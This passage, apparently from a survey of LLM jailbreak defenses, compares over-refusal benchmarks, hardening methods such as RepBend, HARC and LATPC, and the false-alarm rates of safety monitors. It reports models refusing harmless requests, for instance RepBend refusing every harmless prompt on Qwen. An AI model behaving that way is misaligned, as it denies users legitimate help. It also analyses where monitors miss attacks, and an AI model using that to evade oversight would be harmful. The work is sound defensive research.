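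Testers should put as much effort into tuning the defense as into the attack. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better training settings for five of the methods, most of them improved on a combined score for safety and usefulness, by up to 0.32. A defense that fails at its default settings may therefore do better with tuning, but testers should choose the settings before the final attacks begin.

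## What the defenses cost: refused harmless requests and false alarms

A hardened model can refuse harmless requests, and a monitor can flag them as attacks. The model's refusals come from its weights, so a developer needs more training to reduce them. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds, which could be by blocking the request, running a second check or just logging it. The developer can also raise the monitor's threshold at any time to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more attacks.

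Published rates of refused harmless requests and false alarms often come from different kinds of prompts, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose 1% of a million harmless requests sound dangerous. A model that refuses 24% of those and answers everything else declines 2,400 requests, while a monitor that blocks 5% of all harmless requests stops 50,000.

### How the over-refusal tests work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the usual test in this field, contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others use figures of speech, or ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then made small edits to produce 200 harmful questions, for example by changing "a Python process" to "a person" in a question about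 killing one.

Judging a model's refusals requires results on both the harmless and the harmful questions. Mistral-7B without a safety prompt fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also answered even the most dangerous of the harmful ones. Many defense papers, including the one on HARC, report results only for the harmless questions.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues sorted answers by hand and counted partial refusals separately, such as an answer that calls killing time unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport. Llama-2-70B without a system prompt fully refused 14% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 15.6%, so its refusal rate roughly doubles if both count. The judge in the HARC tests counts a hedged answer as compliance if the answer still provides the content. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs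 with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown that also blocks safe neighboring requests.

CoCoNot covers dangerous requests and others that a model should decline, such as those that are incomplete or beyond its abilities. Its over-refusal part contains similar requests that a model should answer. OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest and sorts its harmless prompts by the kind of harm they seem to involve.

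Large sets of harmless test prompts need automatic screening, which can bias them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses FakeHarm, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and screens it partly with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests. Screening removes harmful prompts, but it can also remove harmless ones that classifiers mistake for harmful, which a monitor would be most likely to flag. The effect is probably small here, since screening kept 2,537 of the 2,590 figurative-language prompts.

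None of these tests measures how often models refuse ordinary users. XSTest consists of single English sentences, all phrased as questions, while real users also paste in documents and code, write in other languages and refer back to earlier messages. Its ten prompt types also leave out some kinds of harmless requests that models refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, describes many wrongly refused prompts about persuasion, political disagreement and socially sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website featuring debatable content.

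Missing context may also inflate the rates. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input, some of which refused nearly half of its harmless recordings. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background.

### What each method pays for its safety

The 21 audited models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, and these rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = -0.032). A sample of 21 can't rule out a moderate correlation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.46 to 0.41. The comparison is also between models with different training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training within one model can raise refusals of both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

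The HARC paper has the most useful comparison because Chua and colleagues tested every method on the same two models with the same judge. In the table, "refusal fine-tuning" means ordinary training on refusals. Conditional steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector to the activations while the model runs. RepBend trains the model so that its activations on unsafe prompts move away from those of the original model.

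The last column is a yardstick calculated from the published numbers. Anyone can lower a model's harm score by refusing a random share of all requests. If the undefended model has harm score $H_0$ and refuses a share $R_0$ of harmless requests, random refusal that lowers the harm score to $H$ would raise that share to

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_0)\,\frac{H}{H_0}$$

A method has learned to tell harmful from harmless requests only if its XSTest rate is well below this value.

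| Model | Method | Harm score | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | XSTest refused by random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | – |
| | CircuitBreaker | 0.120 | 11.3% | 5.4% | 75% |
| | Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% | 67% |
| | DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 22.1% | 86% |
| | Conditional steering | 0.355 | 28.3% | 26.2% | 26% |
| | RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
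| | HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% | – |
| | CircuitBreaker | 0.509 | 5.7% | 8.1% | 27% |
| | Refusal fine-tuning | 0.257 | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63% |
| | DPO | 0.324 | 16.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| | Conditional steering | 0.589 | 12.6% | 13.4% | 15% |
| | RepBend | 0.019 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| | HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 81% |

RepBend has the lowest harm score on Qwen, but it refused every harmless prompt in both tests. A program that refused every request would have a harm score of zero and be useless. On both models, RepBend did slightly worse than refusing at random would have.

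The usual tests of general ability would not have exposed this. RepBend's version of Qwen scored 0.763 on MMLU and 0.796 on GSM8K, almost the same as the undefended model. Its scores collapsed only on more open-ended tests. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a word count, the score fell from 0.536 to 0.004. The MMLU and GSM8K prompts included worked examples, which may have led the model to answer instead of refusing.

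These results may not be fair to RepBend as published, because Chua and colleagues reimplemented it after the original training script didn't run with their software. Conditional steering may also have been at a disadvantage, since they describe the refusal vector but no condition for applying it. Applying the vector to every prompt would likely increase refusals of harmless requests, and on Llama the method did no better than random refusal.

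On Llama, CircuitBreaker lowered the harm score by nearly three quarters and added one XSTest refusal. On Qwen, it refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model but gave little protection.

Small differences in the XSTest column mean little, because one prompt changes the rate by about 0.4 percentage points and each method other than HARC had only one training run. The paper describes the test as 250 prompts, but 250 prompts can't produce a rate of 10.9%, and nearly all the published rates fit a total of 230, so some answers may have gone unscored.

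### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) can look low and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and its FPR is $f$, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table is for a hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. RTV caught 88% of GCG prompts with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR). The second row uses a stricter threshold, with an FPR of 1% and an assumed detection rate of 70%.

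| Detector | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% detection, 5% FPR | 880 | 120 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| 70% detection, 1% FPR | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

The stricter threshold removes four fifths of the false alarms but misses two and a half times as many attacks, and more than nine in ten alarms are still false. The 70% detection rate is an assumption, because Derya and Sunar don't report a rate for GCG at 1% FPR. However, RTV's detection of the prompts written against JBShield fell by about a fifth at that setting.

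With 88% detection, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. RTV's test used only 100 harmless prompts, too few to establish a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, the true FPR could be as high as about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

The share of harmful prompts matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, about 15% of the alarms in the first row would be correct. A service under heavy attack can therefore justify a more sensitive monitor than a service that attackers rarely target. With answer monitors, false alarms can also accumulate from token to token.

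### Does a 10% rate on hard prompts predict ordinary use?

With its fixed threshold, SALO flags 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Hu and colleagues argue that its false positive rate would be negligible in real use, where harmless requests are less ambiguous. This is plausible, since most users don't ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process, but Hu and colleagues report no test on ordinary traffic. They acknowledge in their limitations that the fixed threshold doesn't replace testing thresholds on a particular service's traffic.

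The answer depends on how far below the threshold ordinary prompts score, and on how widely their scores vary. Suppose harmless XSTest prompts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the 10% threshold is 1.28. If the scores follow normal distributions, ordinary prompts could have very different FPRs:

| Mean score of ordinary prompts | Standard deviation | FPR |
|---|---|---|
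| -2 | 1 | 0.05% |
| -1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| -1 | 1.5 | 6.4% |

Only the first rate is close to negligible for a service with a million prompts, and even that produces about 500 false alarms.

The third case is realistic because ordinary traffic is more varied than XSTest. Long documents are a particular risk, because SALO uses the highest filter output anywhere in the prompt and was trained only on short prompts. XSTest can't reveal this problem because its questions are one sentence long. Part of SALO's training data came from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Harmless ToxicChat conversations held out from training would be a better, though still imperfect, guide to the FPR in ordinary use.

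### Borderline examples and system prompts

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to train on harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both do this, though ReFAT took its examples from XSTest, which made that test easier for ReFAT. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* instead uses reinforcement learning, where the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness score and a score for not refusing.

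Training on a few borderline examples may not be enough to prevent refusals of harmless requests. Yi, Li and colleagues added 128 OR-Bench prompts to 10,000 other training examples in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025). Before any further correction, their hardened version of Llama-3-8B still refused 52.3% of 130 harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 10.0% for the undefended model. They did not train a version without the 128 examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped.

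Changing the system prompt requires no training, but its effects are hard to predict. Röttger and colleagues found that removing the original system prompt from Llama-2-70B lowered full refusals on XSTest from 38% to 14%. In *AOR-Bench*, instructions to scrutinize requests more closely increased refusals in some models but barely changed or even reduced them in others.

### LATPC: correcting activations while the model runs

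Yi and colleagues' method, LATPC, resembles ReFAT in its training but removes only the coordinates of the refusal direction where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently. The researchers found that before this training, harmless requests that sound harmful mostly grouped with other harmless ones in the model's activations. Afterward they lay between the harmless and harmful groups, which would explain the additional refusals.

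To move them back, LATPC trains a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish harmless requests that sound harmful from ordinary harmless ones. If the classifier gives an activation $h$ a probability above a small threshold $P_0$, LATPC makes the smallest change that brings the probability down to $P_0$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0) - (w^{\top}h + b)}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

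Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constant, and $\operatorname{logit}(P) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Suppose $w$ has length 5 and the raw score $w^{\top}h + b$ is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If $P_0$ is 1%, the raw score has to fall to -4.6, so LATPC moves the activation 6.6 / 5 = 1.32 units in the direction opposite to $w$.

The table shows the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused, then the attack success rate (ASR) of a published jailbreak that was not designed against LATPC.

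| Model | Undefended | ReFAT | LATPC, no calibration | LATPC, calibrated | ASR, no calibration | ASR, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 29.2% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 45.7% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 23.8% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calibration reduced over-refusal by 15 to 38 points, but every model still refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before hardening. The paper's claim that LATPC refuses fewer harmless prompts than ReFAT is doubtful. On Llama-3-8B, calibrated LATPC has an over-refusal rate of 26.2% in the main results but 36.2% in the calibration test, which is higher than ReFAT's 29.2%. The second figure is consistent with the paper's reported reduction of 16.1 points. On Gemma-7B, LATPC refused more than ReFAT in both sets of results.

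The calibration data may also make the method look better than it is. It has 130 prompts, 13 from each of OR-Bench's ten categories, and the test has the same number. Yi and colleagues say that the calibration prompts don't overlap with the adversarial training data, but in describing the data they don't say whether these prompts overlap with the test prompts.

Calibration had inconsistent effects on safety, more than doubling the ASR on Mistral-7B but cutting it by 54 points on Llama-3-8B. The classifier is trained only on two kinds of harmless request, so it may well treat a harmful request as one that only sounds harmful. LATPC would then move the request's activation toward the harmless group, much as a jailbreak does, which could explain the increase on Mistral-7B. Yi and colleagues don't explain why Llama-3-8B became safer, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

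Yi and colleagues' version of ReFAT lowered GCG's attack success rate from 20.8% to 0.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 52.8% to 13.8% on Mistral-7B, which supports the original claim about GCG. But this version nearly tripled over-refusal on Llama-3-8B, whereas Yu and colleagues had found almost no change on XSTest.

### Sending flagged prompts to a second check

A monitor's false alarms matter much less if flagged prompts go to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of being refused. In the base-rate example, the monitor flags 880 harmful and 49,950 harmless prompts. Suppose the second classifier blocks 90% of those harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks 792 harmful and 999 harmless prompts, so 44% of its blocks are correct. Only about 5% of all prompts are delayed by the second check.

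Anthropic's two-stage system works this way, and its second check cleared about 99% of the traffic that the probe had escalated.

The second classifier's 2% false positive rate in the example is optimistic if it was measured on ordinary traffic. The classifier receives only prompts that the first monitor flagged, and many of the harmless ones will also score as suspicious on the second check. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of these harmless prompts, the system would block 9,990 of them, as many as the single detector with a 1% FPR. It would still catch 792 harmful prompts, compared with 700 for that detector. Developers should therefore measure the second classifier's error rate on harmless prompts that the first monitor flagged.
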